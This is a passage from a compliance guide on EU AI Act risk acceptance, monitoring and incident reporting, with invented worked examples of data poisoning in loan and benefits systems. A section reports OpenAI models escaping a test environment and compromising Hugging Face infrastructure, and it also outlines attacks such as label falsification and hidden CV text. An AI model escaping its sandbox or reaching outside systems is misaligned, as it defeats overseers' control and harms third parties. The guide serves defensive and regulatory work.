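The person who signs off on a risk needs the authority to delay the release and should not have built the measures. A security engineer can judge whether the test was sound, but whether it is acceptable for 50 people to be wrongly refused credit is not a technical question. The lender should know about the risk because it monitors the refusals, but the firm keeps its own duty even if the lender agrees to the risk.

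Recording the objection is useful even if the managing director rejects it. Here the engineer has identified a way for one attacker to control eight brokers' uploads at once, which would be 8% of the data and far more than the firm has tested. The firm should investigate this possibility before anyone signs.

### When to look at the decision again

An acceptance is valid only while its assumptions hold, so the firm can turn each assumption into a trigger. The entry above has to go back to the managing director if the number of brokers changes, if monitoring becomes slower or if two brokers merge. Other events affect many entries at once:

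- a new data source, model component or type of user
- a published attack that beats a defence the firm relies on
- a practical new defence against a risk that the firm accepted because there was none
- more attempts in a month than the estimate allows for
- a serious incident, in this system or a similar one

A firm that retrains its model every month cannot repeat the whole assessment each time. It can run a short, fixed set of tests on every version and start a full review only if a result crosses a limit. The firm should compare each version with the one the managing director accepted, rather than the previous one, because small declines can add up. If each version is allowed to be 0.2 percentage points worse than the last, the model could get 2.4 points worse in a year without triggering a full review.

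## Monitoring and incident reporting

The managing director accepted the risk that three or four brokers would cooperate, assuming that monitoring would detect them within four months. The file contains many assumptions like this one, and the firm can check them only by measuring what happens after release.

### From a register entry to an alarm

Each entry in the risk register should lead to a signal that someone measures, a threshold that triggers action, a named person and a route for reporting. For the loan firm's systems, with invented thresholds, the list might start like this:

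| Risk | Signal | Threshold | Who acts first | Who hears next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brokers poison the training data | Refusal rate by district | Two standard errors above normal for a check, three for an alarm | Data engineer | Head of compliance, then the authority |
| An applicant alters a payslip | Income on the payslip differs from the employer's figure | 2% of payslips in a month | Lender's fraud team | Firm's head of security |
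| An attacker copies the loan model | Near-identical applications | Ten from one sender in a week | Lender's security team | Firm's head of security |
| The summariser repeats training letters | A summary shares a long passage with another person's letter | One case | Lender's data-protection officer | Firm's head of compliance, then the privacy authority |
| The model becomes outdated | Defaults exceed the model's prediction | One percentage point over a quarter | Data engineer | Managing director |

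The first threshold needs some arithmetic. Suppose the lender normally refuses 30% of applicants from a district that sends 250 applications a month. Chance alone typically moves the monthly rate by one standard error, which is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 250) = 0.029

or 2.9 percentage points. In the firm's test, poisoning 4% of the data raised refusals by 5.1 points. That is less than two standard errors, so a single month of data could easily hide it. Four months bring 1,000 applications and a standard error of 1.45 points. An alarm set at three standard errors then goes off at 4.35 points, and an attack of this size would trigger the four-month check only about seven times in ten. The managing director's assumption is therefore too optimistic, and so is the estimate of 50 wrongful refusals that depends on it.

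A limit of two standard errors would catch the attack more than nine times in ten. But if the firm watches 40 districts, that limit would also produce about one false alarm a month, compared with fewer than one a year for a limit of three standard errors. A reasonable compromise is to use both limits, with the data engineer looking through the uploads when the lower one is crossed and the head of compliance getting involved when the higher one is crossed.

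The register should name a person and a deputy for each signal, because some legal deadlines are measured in hours. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers much larger companies, but its four responsibilities also suit a small firm: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. At the loan firm, the managing director could oversee the poisoning risk, the head of security could own it, and the data engineer could monitor it. Someone else should handle assurance and could test the alarm by feeding it invented refusals.

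### The monitoring plan

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. The provider does this under the monitoring plan in the technical documentation.

The Act originally required the Commission to prescribe a template for the plan. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's guide to the 2026 amendment, the Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template. That is only three months before the loan firm's deadline, so the firm cannot sensibly wait for the guidance.

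Most of the signals in the table come from the lender. The plan should therefore say which data the lender sends, how often and in what form, and the contract should require the lender to send it. The plan should also treat missing data as a signal, because if the lender's monthly file stops arriving, the refusal rates on the firm's dashboard will stay at their last normal value.

### What counts as a serious incident

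Crossing a threshold starts an internal check. The duty to report to an authority arises only if there is a serious incident, which the Act defines as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) proposes how to interpret each of them:

| Harm listed in the Act | Proposed interpretation |
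|---|---|
| Death, or serious harm to a person's health | Includes a hospital stay, lasting or temporary impairment, and serious psychological illness |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Irreversible if, for example, someone has to rebuild physical infrastructure or nobody can restore essential records |
| Infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights | Only significant interference with rights on a large scale |
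| Serious harm to property or the environment | Property that is no longer usable for its purpose, with damage above 5% of the purchase price; for the environment, the extent, duration and reversibility of the damage |

For a loan model, the most important reportable incidents are infringements of fundamental rights. One of the Commission's examples is a credit-scoring system that excludes people who live in certain neighbourhoods, which is close to what the dishonest broker does. But the draft gives no number for "large scale", so it is unclear whether fifty wrongful refusals would be enough.

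The legal basis for this filter is also weak. The Act applies the word "serious" to the other harms but not to fundamental rights. The European Commission argues that the heading "serious incident" justifies a narrow reading, and that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. A court could read the Act more literally. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* raises the broader problem of applying the threshold uniformly when the whole reporting process depends on it. The loan firm would be wise to write its own rule in advance, such as reporting any confirmed pattern of wrongful refusals linked to ethnicity, however few there are.

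The Commission's draft ties "malfunction" more closely to the risk file, because a system malfunctions when it fails to achieve the performance stated in its technical documentation. If the firm has documented only an overall accuracy of 94%, a targeted attack may succeed without reducing accuracy below that figure. Stating an acceptable error rate for each district makes such a failure easier to recognise. It also gives the firm more targets it could miss, so a provider that wants to avoid reports has a reason to promise little.

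### The causal link

A report is due only if the system caused the harm or probably caused it. Under the draft's "but for" test, the causal link exists if the harm would not have happened in the same form without the incident or malfunction. The link can run through a human decision. In one of the European Commission's examples, a lender refuses a loan because the system wrongly flagged the applicant as unreliable. This example illustrates only causation, since a single refusal would hardly meet the proposed threshold of large-scale interference.

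The Commission's draft would exclude harm that results from wrong or unexpected use by the system's users, but it does not discuss attackers. A broker who uploads false records is not a user in the ordinary sense, and the resulting misclassification is something the draft lists as a typical incident or malfunction. The provider should arguably still have to report a failure that someone caused deliberately, particularly since Article 15 requires it to defend against such attacks. A fraudster who fills in the web form is a harder case, because they may count as a user. But if the risk file already lists that fraud as foreseeable misuse, the provider can hardly call it unexpected.

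### When the clock starts

The text of the article, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page, requires the provider to report immediately once it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. The following limits are the latest permitted dates:

| Event | Limit after awareness |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days; a suspected link is enough to require a report |
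| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days |

A firm that is sure of the cause on day 3 cannot wait until day 15 to report the incident. If a firm is still unsure as the deadline approaches, it can send an incomplete report and complete it later.

A widespread infringement harms the collective interests of people in several EU countries. One form is the same unlawful practice by the same operator in at least three countries at once. Under the Commission's draft, the event must also be a serious incident. If the lender's poisoned model discriminates in four countries, the reporting deadline could fall from 15 days to two. This is uncertain because the draft's examples of collective interests are public health, environmental protection and democratic institutions, which are not closely related to access to credit. Submitting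 an incomplete report within two days would be the safe choice.

Under the Act, the fifteen-day deadline runs from the day when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. Suppose the lender discovers the wrongful refusals on 1 March and tells the firm on 5 March. The deadline is 16 March if the lender's knowledge counts, and 20 March if only the firm's does. The European Commission's draft mostly refers to the provider's awareness but in one place says "provider/deployer", so the firm should work to the earlier date. The draft also gives the deployer 24 hours to inform the provider. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties.

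Neither the Act nor the draft specifies how certain someone must be to count as aware. Under the GDPR, data-protection authorities treat an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has happened. By that standard, an alarm at two standard errors would not start the reporting period, but an engineer's discovery of 1,000 invented defaults probably would. The firm should log the time of each step so that it can defend the date it gives for becoming aware.

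### Investigating without destroying the evidence

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk of the incident and take corrective action. It must also cooperate with the authorities, which under the draft means answering within 24 hours. Until it has informed them, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

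Preserving evidence conflicts with what engineers normally do. Under the loan firm's plan for a poisoning attack, developers delete the false records and retrain the model, which would remove the best evidence. The scheduled monthly retraining could also remove it without anyone deciding to. The European Commission lists software updates to the affected components, overwritten training data, disabled monitoring tools and changed log files as warning signs.

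It would be wrong to leave a discriminatory model running in order to preserve it. Article 73 literally restricts investigations, so a provider could argue that an emergency switch to an older model is something else. The draft is broader and covers any change that could harm the authorities' assessment. But the provider only has to inform the authorities and does not need their permission. The firm can therefore proceed in this order:

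1. Stop the next retraining and the automatic deletion of logs.
2. Copy the model, its training data, settings and logs to storage that the developers cannot change, and record the digital fingerprints.
3. Tell the authority what the firm is about to change and why.
4. Switch the lender to the last clean version.
5. Repair and retrain on a separate copy.

With some preparation, a firm could complete the first four steps in an afternoon. A firm that has never tried them may find that its logs go back only 30 days.

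The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. These can include a recall or a ban on selling the system (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025). Failing to report can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The reporting form, field by field

Along with the guidance, the Commission published a draft form, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025). Many of its fields ask for information that a good risk file already contains:

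| Field | Content | What the firm can prepare |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Receiving authority and its reference number | The authority for each country where the lender operates |
| 1.2a–d | Dates of the report, the incident, its detection and the provider's awareness | Nothing, but the monitoring log should supply them |
| 1.2e–f | Initial, follow-up, combined or final report; date of the next one | A reporting calendar |
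| 1.2g | Kind of harm | The expected kind for each register entry |
| 1.3.1–1.3.4 | Who submits the report, with contact details | All of it |
| 1.3.5 | Reports already made under other laws | A list of the laws that apply |
| 2.1 | Registration number in the EU database | All of it |
| 2.2 | Name, description, intended purpose, model, serial and batch numbers, versions | All except the version in use that day |
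| 3.1 | What went wrong, the effects and the likely cause | The threat description, as a first hypothesis |
| 3.2 | Number of users affected, who operated the system, remedial action | The operator, and a method for counting people |
| 3.3 | Contact details of the person who first reported the incident | The lender's contact person |
| 4.1 | Preliminary findings, first actions, further investigations | The response plan and the list of untested attacks |
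| 4.2a | Root cause and conclusion | Possible causes, from the list of vulnerabilities |
| 4.2b | Why the incident is not reportable after all | The firm's written criteria |
| 4.2c | Whether the provider has reviewed the risk assessment, whether it is still adequate, and the results | Nothing |
| 5 | General comments, declaration and date | Nothing |

The firm could keep a partly completed form for each of its most serious risks and practise with one of them every year.

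Some fields fit AI systems badly. Batch numbers, firmware versions and a "manufacturer awareness date of reportability" look like leftovers from medical-device reporting. A provider could also misread that last label to mean that the reporting period starts when it decides that an incident is reportable. Field 3.2 is for the number of users, but the loan system's users are the lender's clerks, and the people it harms are applicants. The form also has no separate field for whether someone attacked the system, so the firm should put both the number of applicants and any evidence of an attack in field 3.1.

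If a provider is unsure whether an incident is reportable, it can file an initial report and later use field 1.2e to close it as non-reportable. The form also states that submitting it is not a conclusion that the system failed or caused the harm. This makes early reporting less risky, although a court hearing an applicant's claim may still consider the report's contents.

### Whether Article 73 applies yet

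The Act required the Commission to issue its guidance by 2 August 2025, but the draft came out on 26 September, with comments due by 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The draft still contained placeholders and an unfinished sentence. When the Commission proposed the amendment later in November, it described the guidance as still under preparation. It appears not to have published a final version by early December 2026, so providers should treat the interpretations above as provisional.

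The amendment postponed the first three sections of Chapter III of the Act, but Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reporting, are in a later chapter. A&O Shearman gives 2 August 2026 as the date the remaining provisions began to apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* concludes that providers of AI in certain regulated products have had to monitor and report since then.

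However, Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed. It is hard to see how a provider could have to report on a high-risk system before the law classifies any system as high-risk. On that reading, the duty starts in practice on 2 December 2027 for the loan model and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The deployer's duty to inform the provider has also been postponed. If an AI-controlled machine causes an injury before 2028, its manufacturer should still take legal advice, because Digital Policy Alert's reading is possible and an unnecessary report has few drawbacks.

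The exemption for systems already on the market also covers incident reporting, so a loan model released in 2026 might never have to comply with Article 73 if its design does not change significantly.

### Parallel reporting duties

One event can require several reports. NIS2 is the EU's cybersecurity directive for essential and important organisations, and DORA is its regulation on the digital resilience of the financial sector. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page.

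| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident | 15, 10 or 2 days |
| NIS2 | Essential and important organisations | Significant incident, such as severe disruption of services | Early warning in 24 hours; notification in 72 hours; final report a month after the notification |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer of a product with digital elements | Actively exploited vulnerability, or severe incident affecting the product's security | Early warning in 24 hours; notification in 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix is available, or a month after the notification of an incident |
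| DORA | Financial companies | Major incident affecting information technology | First notice within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major and 24 hours of awareness; update within 72 hours of the first notice; final report a month after the update |
| GDPR | Controller of personal data | Personal-data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours where feasible; affected people without undue delay if the risk is high |
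| Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturer | Serious incident with a device | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious deterioration in health; 2 for a serious public-health threat |

In November 2025 the Commission also proposed extending the GDPR limit to 96 hours and creating a single entry point for several of these reports. A provider should therefore check the current rules before copying the table.

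Suppose a thief uses a flaw in the firm's software to steal the letter summariser, whose weights probably count as personal data. The firm may have to send its first notice under the Cyber Resilience Act within 24 hours and a GDPR notification within 72 hours. If the theft disrupts the lender's business, the lender may have to report under DORA even sooner. DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) recommends that companies check that their internal incident scales use words such as "serious" and "substantial" consistently. Each law still has its own test, so the scale needs a separate yes or no for each one.

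### Who reports only fundamental-rights harm

Article 73(9) limits double reporting. If the provider of an Annex III system already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, the only incidents it must report under the AI Act are infringements of fundamental rights. Article 73(10) has a similar rule for medical devices. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* explains that the provider reports the underlying event under the sector's own law and only its fundamental-rights aspect under the AI Act.

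For Annex III systems, the limit on what a provider must report depends on the provider's own reporting duties under other laws. A bank that built its own loan model would probably qualify because it reports under DORA. A software firm does not qualify merely because its customer is a bank. This makes little practical difference for credit scoring, because the most likely serious harm is discrimination, which every provider must report.

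In a draft, the European Commission proposes that providers of AI systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity or water, report only fundamental-rights harm under the AI Act, for example when software cuts power mainly to low-income areas. A lasting blackout would be reported to other authorities under NIS2 or the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a related law on essential services. The AI Act's two-day reporting limit for infrastructure would then apply to few incidents. Elsewhere in the draft, however, the Commission writes that an irreversible disruption reported under NIS2 should also count as a serious incident under the AI Act.

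The European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting* left open whether five other laws impose equivalent duties. For each law, respondents could answer "always", "sometimes" or "never". "Sometimes" seems right for the GDPR, because a report about leaked letters would not alert the privacy authority to a loan model that discriminates without leaking anything.

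### Attacks that nobody has to report

Article 73 requires reports only for incidents that lead to a listed harm, so a successful attack may not be reportable. Nobody has suffered a listed harm if staff find 1,000 fake defaults in the training data before the loan model is retrained, if a competitor copies that model through the web form, or if hidden text in a CV gets its author an undeserved interview. Other laws cover some of these cases, especially those involving personal data or a software flaw, but the reports go to different authorities and may not include details of how the attack on the model worked.

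The Commission justifies a high threshold on the grounds that authorities could be overwhelmed by reports. This concern is fair for everyday errors but less convincing for attacks, because the attacker can try again elsewhere. For example, a broker who fails at one firm may already be uploading the same records to another, which would benefit from a warning even though the first firm suffered no harm.

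The firm should therefore keep an internal log with a lower threshold than the Act's. It could include every confirmed attack, every failed defence and every alarm with an unexpected cause. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) places a case of misbehaviour by an OpenAI system below the Act's threshold, which shows that large providers face the problem too.

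### OpenAI, Hugging Face and Article 55

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. They compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026).

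Article 73 was not the relevant rule, since this was a test of the models themselves and not the use of a high-risk system. Article 55 has a separate duty for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, whose failures could cause harm on a large scale. A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes them, and the two regimes compare as follows:

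| | Article 73 | Article 55 with the Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | National market surveillance authority | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Serious cybersecurity breach with no other listed harm | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Other limits | 2, 10 and 15 days | 2, 10 and 15 days |
| Follow-up | A complete report, with no fixed date | An update every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
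| Near misses | Not covered | Relevant patterns found in monitoring |

The Code requires providers of systemic-risk models to report stolen weights within five days, but Article 73 may not require providers of hiring or credit models to report such a theft.

Reports under the Code should also include better information about attacks. The Code's nine items include the chain of events, the available evidence, the inputs that led to the harmful output, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The Commission published a matching form on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. A provider of a high-risk system could use the same items for its internal log.

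Lawyers and consultants disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident. Bastians and Herbosch argue that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required even this report.

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which favours Hennis if the models were unreleased. The Code supports the other side because its commitments cover a model's whole life and expressly include serious cybersecurity breaches. But a voluntary code cannot easily create a duty that the Act excludes. The Act also defines a serious incident only for AI systems, and the European Commission relies on separate guidelines to apply the term to models.

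OpenAI's decision to report does not settle the legal question, since a company may report out of caution. Bastians and Herbosch's warning about future incidents is the more important part of their argument. This time, an outside victim could have made the events public. If a model escapes from a test and nobody outside notices, the authorities will depend on the developer's willingness to tell them.

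*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), citing the news outlet Rapporteur, reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response.

The case is also relevant to how providers of high-risk systems run their own tests. The loan firm's system description covers the working system, but its testers also run attack programs, sometimes with the help of AI agents. If an agent meant to attack a copy of the CV screener can reach the internet, the test is a threat to other people's systems. The test needs its own register entry, with network limits and a person who can stop it.

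### Voluntary sharing

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) distinguishes an AI incident, which causes actual harm, from an AI hazard, which could have caused harm. The Act lacks this useful distinction. The invented defaults that staff caught in time would be a hazard. In 2025, the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria so that countries can compare reports. The European Commission wants the AI Act's reporting system to match it where possible.

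MITRE runs a confidential scheme in which organisations submit reports of attacks on AI systems and participants receive anonymised versions. This suits a firm that wants to warn others about a broker's method without telling its own customers that someone poisoned its data. But readers cannot easily check an anonymised report or ask its author for missing details.

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, but it is biased towards newsworthy events, so it is a poor place to look for low-profile attacks on credit models. Under NIS2, organisations can also voluntarily report near misses to national cybersecurity teams, which may be the quickest way to warn other potential victims in the same country.

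A useful report describes what access the attacker had, which defence failed and which signal revealed the attack. The loan firm can report that 1,000 invented defaults from one district got past a check against bank statements. It should leave out the borrowers' data and its current alarm settings, and have a lawyer check any accusation against a named broker.

### Reopening the assessment

Field 4.2c of the Commission's form requires the provider to say whether it has reviewed its risk assessment and whether the assessment is still adequate. "Still adequate" can be an honest answer if the file predicted the event, including its size. Often the review will show that something was missing. Suppose three brokers do cooperate and the monitoring detects them after six months:

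| Part of the file | What the review finds | Change |
|---|---|---|
| System description | The three brokers use the same software supplier | The supplier goes into the data-flow table |
| Attacker model | One person at the supplier controlled all three uploads | New entry for an attacker who controls up to eight brokers |
| Measures | The fake bank statements matched the fake loans | Staff get statements directly from the banks |
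| Tests | Developers never tested fakes with matching statements | New test at 8% of the data |
| Monitoring | Detection took six months instead of four | Check at two standard errors |
| Likelihood | The estimate was 0.1% to 2% a year | New estimate |

The new estimate should probably lie outside the old range. Suppose the staff had originally given a 47.5% chance that the true rate was 0.1% a year, a 47.5% chance that it was 2%, and a 5% chance that they were badly wrong and it was 20%. Under these three rates, the probability of seeing the attack in the first year is

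0.475 × 0.001 + 0.475 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.020

The last term contributes 0.010, or half of the total. After the attack, the staff should therefore put the probability that the true rate is 20% at about one half, and their average estimate rises to 11% a year. At 50 wrongful refusals per attack, that means 5.5 a year, well above the firm's limit of 2 for a single threat. The longer detection time raises this figure further. The managing director's acceptance is no longer valid, and the firm has to improve the design before it can ask for a new one.

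The review should also cover other entries that rely on the same failed measure. If someone can forge bank statements to match invented loans, the lender's income checks may have the same weakness. Other customers who use the model also need to know, even if their figures look normal.

The firm should keep the old assessment unchanged and date the new one. The authority will want to see what the firm believed before the incident, and quietly correcting the old file would make even an honest mistake look like concealment.

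## A worked example: assessing a benefits-eligibility system

A small company sells a system that recommends whether a family should receive public aid, and a caseworker makes the decision. This example follows one threat to the system, a contractor who falsifies training labels, from its first entry in the risk register, through an incident, to the revised entry.

### What comes from the guides and what is invented

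The system is adapted from a use case that AESIA repeats across its guides and describes most fully in its guide of practical examples (AESIA, 2025). AESIA's version predicts a family's short-term risk of social exclusion and itself determines whether the family gets aid and roughly how much. The version here only makes recommendations, but it is regulated just as strictly. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page classes a system that recommends unemployment benefits to a case handler as high-risk.

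| Detail | From the guides | Invented |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A decision on access and a range for the amount | A recommendation to approve or refuse |
| Organisations | A small or medium-sized provider; national, regional and local administrations that can run the system on their own servers | Ten administrations, all in Spain |
| Training data | Ten years of anonymised decisions to grant or refuse aid | 200,000 records, whose labels a contractor updates when the rules change |
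| Inputs | The application, reports from social services and primary care, tax and land-registry data | None |
| People with access | Data scientists, AI experts, developers, project managers, systems staff | The contractor |
| Threat | Altered labels, but in the workplace attendance system | Altered labels in the aid system |
| Incident | An alarm reveals that the system disregards a group, such as single-parent families | The cause, the dates and all numbers |

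The contractor is the most important addition. AESIA recommends a matrix of assets and the people who can reach them, but its list for the aid system includes no outside labeller, so a firm that copied the list would miss this attacker. AESIA's measures for the system, such as differential privacy and checks for out-of-range inputs, would not catch a false label. Anonymising the records does not help either, because the contractor needs to know only the type of family to decide which labels to change.

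### The register entry

The contractor targets single parents with part-time jobs. They became eligible only in 2026, so 1,500 of the 200,000 training records concern them. Changing the labels on 1,000 of those records affects 0.5% of the training data but two thirds of the records for this group. Every figure in the entry is invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference | R-07, version 3, 14 January 2028, for system version 6 |
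| Asset | The labels ("eligible" or "not eligible") of 200,000 training records |
| Attacker model | A contractor who may edit any label and wants the system to refuse single parents. Knows the eligibility rules and sees each family's type and working hours. Cannot reach the model, the test set or the label-repair program |
| Route | During a rule update, the contractor changes 1,000 labels to "not eligible"; the firm retrains and the ten administrations install the new version |
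| Harm | Eligible families go without aid. About 4,000 single parents with part-time jobs apply each year; 85% are women, so this may also be sex discrimination |
| Existing measures | (1) A program compares each label with those of similar families outside the group and replaces labels that don't fit. (2) Version control records who changed what. (3) A caseworker rereads 200 random labels after the program has run. (4) The firm checks refusal rates for 20 groups every month |
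| Test | Developers change 1,000 labels in a copy, retrain, and count wrongful refusals among 500 separate applications from the group; ten runs |
| Threshold, set beforehand | Wrongful refusals rise by no more than 10 percentage points in any run |
| Results | Largest rise 60 points without measures and 9 with them; the program repaired 850 of the 1,000 labels |
| Score | 8 before measures, 4 after; the limit is 4 or lower |
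| Residual-risk decision | Accepted by the managing director: about 30 wrongful refusals per attack, against a limit of 50. Valid only while the monthly alarm works |
| Owner | Head of data; the lead developer is deputy |
| Review date | 30 September 2028, or earlier if the contractor or the rules change |
| Monitoring signal | Share of the group that the system recommends refusing; normally 30%, alert at 35% in any month |
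| Incident trigger | Caseworkers confirm wrongful refusals with a common cause; the head of compliance decides within two working days whether to report |
| Not tested | A contractor who knows how the repair program works; changes spread over several groups |

### The arithmetic behind the decision

Without measures, the attack would wrongly refuse 60% of 4,000 applicants, or 2,400 people, if nobody noticed for a year. The repair program would reduce this to 9%, or 360 people. If the firm also detected the attack within one month and applications were spread evenly over the year, the attack would wrongly refuse about 30 people (360 / 12).

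These figures assume that caseworkers follow every recommendation. Some would probably notice an odd refusal, but the firm has not tested how many, so it does not count this as a safeguard.

The scores use the scales in AESIA's risk-management guide (2025), with probability from 1 to 3 and impact from 1 to 5. The guide's example sets the "risk appetite", or limit, at 4. AESIA calls the exercise qualitative and subjective and lets the provider define each level. Here, probability 2 means a chance of 1% to under 10% a year, and impacts 2, 3 and 4 mean tens, hundreds and thousands of people affected. The staff estimate a 1% to 4% chance of an attack each year.

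| | No measures | Monthly alarm only | Repair program only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals per attack | 2,400 | 200 | 360 | 30 |
| Average per year | 24 to 96 | 2 to 8 | 3.6 to 14.4 | 0.3 to 1.2 |
| Score | 2 × 4 = 8 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 2 = 4 |

The harm falls by a factor of 80 but the score only halves, so the entry needs both figures. The limit also needs precise wording. In AESIA's own example, measures reduce a score from 12 to 4, which the guide describes as below a threshold of 4. The firm avoids this ambiguity by writing "4 or lower".

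The table also shows that neither measure is enough alone. If the alarm stops working, the score returns to 6 and the managing director's acceptance lapses.

In the serious-incident guide from AESIA (2025), the administrations that use the system notice the problem through an alarm. But each of the ten sees only about 33 applicants from the group a month, which gives a standard error of 8 percentage points, so a rise of 9 points could easily occur by chance. The administrations therefore have to send their monthly counts to the firm. Together they see about 333 of these applicants a month, which lowers the standard error to 2.5 points, and the same rise would cross the alert level more than nine times in ten. With 20 groups of this size, the firm should also expect five or six false alarms a year.

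### From the alert to the report

Suppose the contractor carries out the attack in January 2028, and the administrations install version 6 on 1 March.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 3 April, 09:10 | The March counts arrive. The system recommended refusing 130 of 333 applicants from the group, or 39%. The head of data opens an incident log |
| 3 April, 11:00 | The firm stops the next retraining and the deletion of logs, and asks the administrations to keep theirs. Caseworkers start deciding the group's applications without the system |
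| 3 April, 15:00 | The administrations run version 5 on the same 333 applications. It recommends refusing 100 |
| Tuesday 4 April | Caseworkers reread the other 30 files and find that all 30 families were eligible. They find three more wrongful refusals from 1 to 3 April. The firm records this as the day it became aware of the incident |
| Wednesday 5 April | The firm copies the model, labels and logs and records their fingerprints. Working on the copies, developers trace 1,000 changes to the contractor's account and suspend it |
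| Thursday 6 April | The head of compliance decides that the incident is reportable. The firm sends an initial report and tells the authority that it is about to replace version 6 |
| Friday 7 April | The administrations return to version 5. It predates the latest rule change, so caseworkers apply that change by hand |
| Wednesday 12 April | The administrations grant the 33 families their aid, with back payments |
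| Friday 28 April | The firm sends its final report and approves the revised register entry |

The most useful step is removing the group's applications from the system at 11:00 on the first day. This stops the harm at once and leaves the model, data and settings untouched for the investigation. About one more family would have lost its aid for each day of delay.

Running version 5 on the same applications is nearly as useful. It shows whether refusals rose because of a change in the model or a change in the applicants, since a recession or a new form could also raise them. It also identifies the people to compensate. The firm could not do this if it had kept only the latest version.

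If the firm became aware on 4 April, the 15-day legal limit ends on 19 April. An authority might count from the alert instead, so the firm treats 18 April as its deadline. In the European Commission's draft form, the firm enters 1 March to 3 April as the dates of the incident and 3 April at 09:10 as the time of detection.

### Whether 33 refusals are reportable

Version 5 would have recommended aid for all 33 families, and the caseworkers who refused them were following version 6's recommendations. This is enough to establish an indirect causal link.

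It is harder to say whether 33 refusals are enough, because the European Commission's draft requires large-scale interference with rights but gives no number for it. One of its examples is a model that systematically rejects loan applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods because it uses postcodes. AESIA sets a lower threshold for this system and wants the provider to notify the authority of any discrimination in granting aid, for instance by sex or birth. Neither document is binding.

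The head of compliance decides to report and records three reasons. First, the refusals were systematic and affected mostly women. Second, without the alarm there would have been about 360 refusals in a year. Third, the Commission lists early warning as the first purpose of the reporting duty, which would make little sense if a provider had to wait for more victims. The decision would have been harder if the 33 families had had nothing in common.

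AESIA also treats only fundamental-rights harm as reportable because the aid system falls under Annex III. The firm should not copy this approach, because the exception that limits reporting in this way also requires equivalent reporting duties, which a small software company may lack. This makes no difference to the 33 refusals, but it would if a wrongful refusal contributed to someone's death.

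After receiving the report, the authority has to inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights. The firm should therefore expect questions about discrimination as well as security, and have the refusal rates for all 20 groups ready.

### The revised entry

The investigation finds that the firm already had the evidence when it trained version 6. The repair program replaced 850 false labels, all from one group and one account, and logged every replacement, but nobody read the log.

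The caseworker's check came too late to help. Once the program had run, only 150 false labels remained among 200,000, so the chance that a random sample of 200 contained none was

(1 − 150/200,000)^200 = 0.86

The firm can do much better with the same amount of work by having the caseworker reread ten labels from each of the 20 groups before the program runs. At that point, two thirds of the labels in the targeted group are still false, so the chance that all ten from that group are correct is (1/3)^10, or about 1 in 59,000. The caseworker would typically find six or seven false labels, which is hard to mistake for carelessness.

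| Field | Version 3, January | Version 4, April |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading labels | 200 at random, after repair | Ten from each of 20 groups, before repair |
| Repair log | Nobody has to read it | Training stops if the program replaces more than 2% of any group's labels |
| Contractor's access | May edit any label | A second person approves every batch of changes |
| Chance of an attack | 1% to 4% a year | 5% to 30% a year |
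| Score | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 × 2 = 6, before the new measures |
| Test | 1,000 changes in one group | Also 1,000 changes spread over all 20 groups |
| Decision | Accepted | Not accepted; version 5 stays in use until the new measures pass the test |
| Review date | 30 September 2028 | 31 May 2028 |

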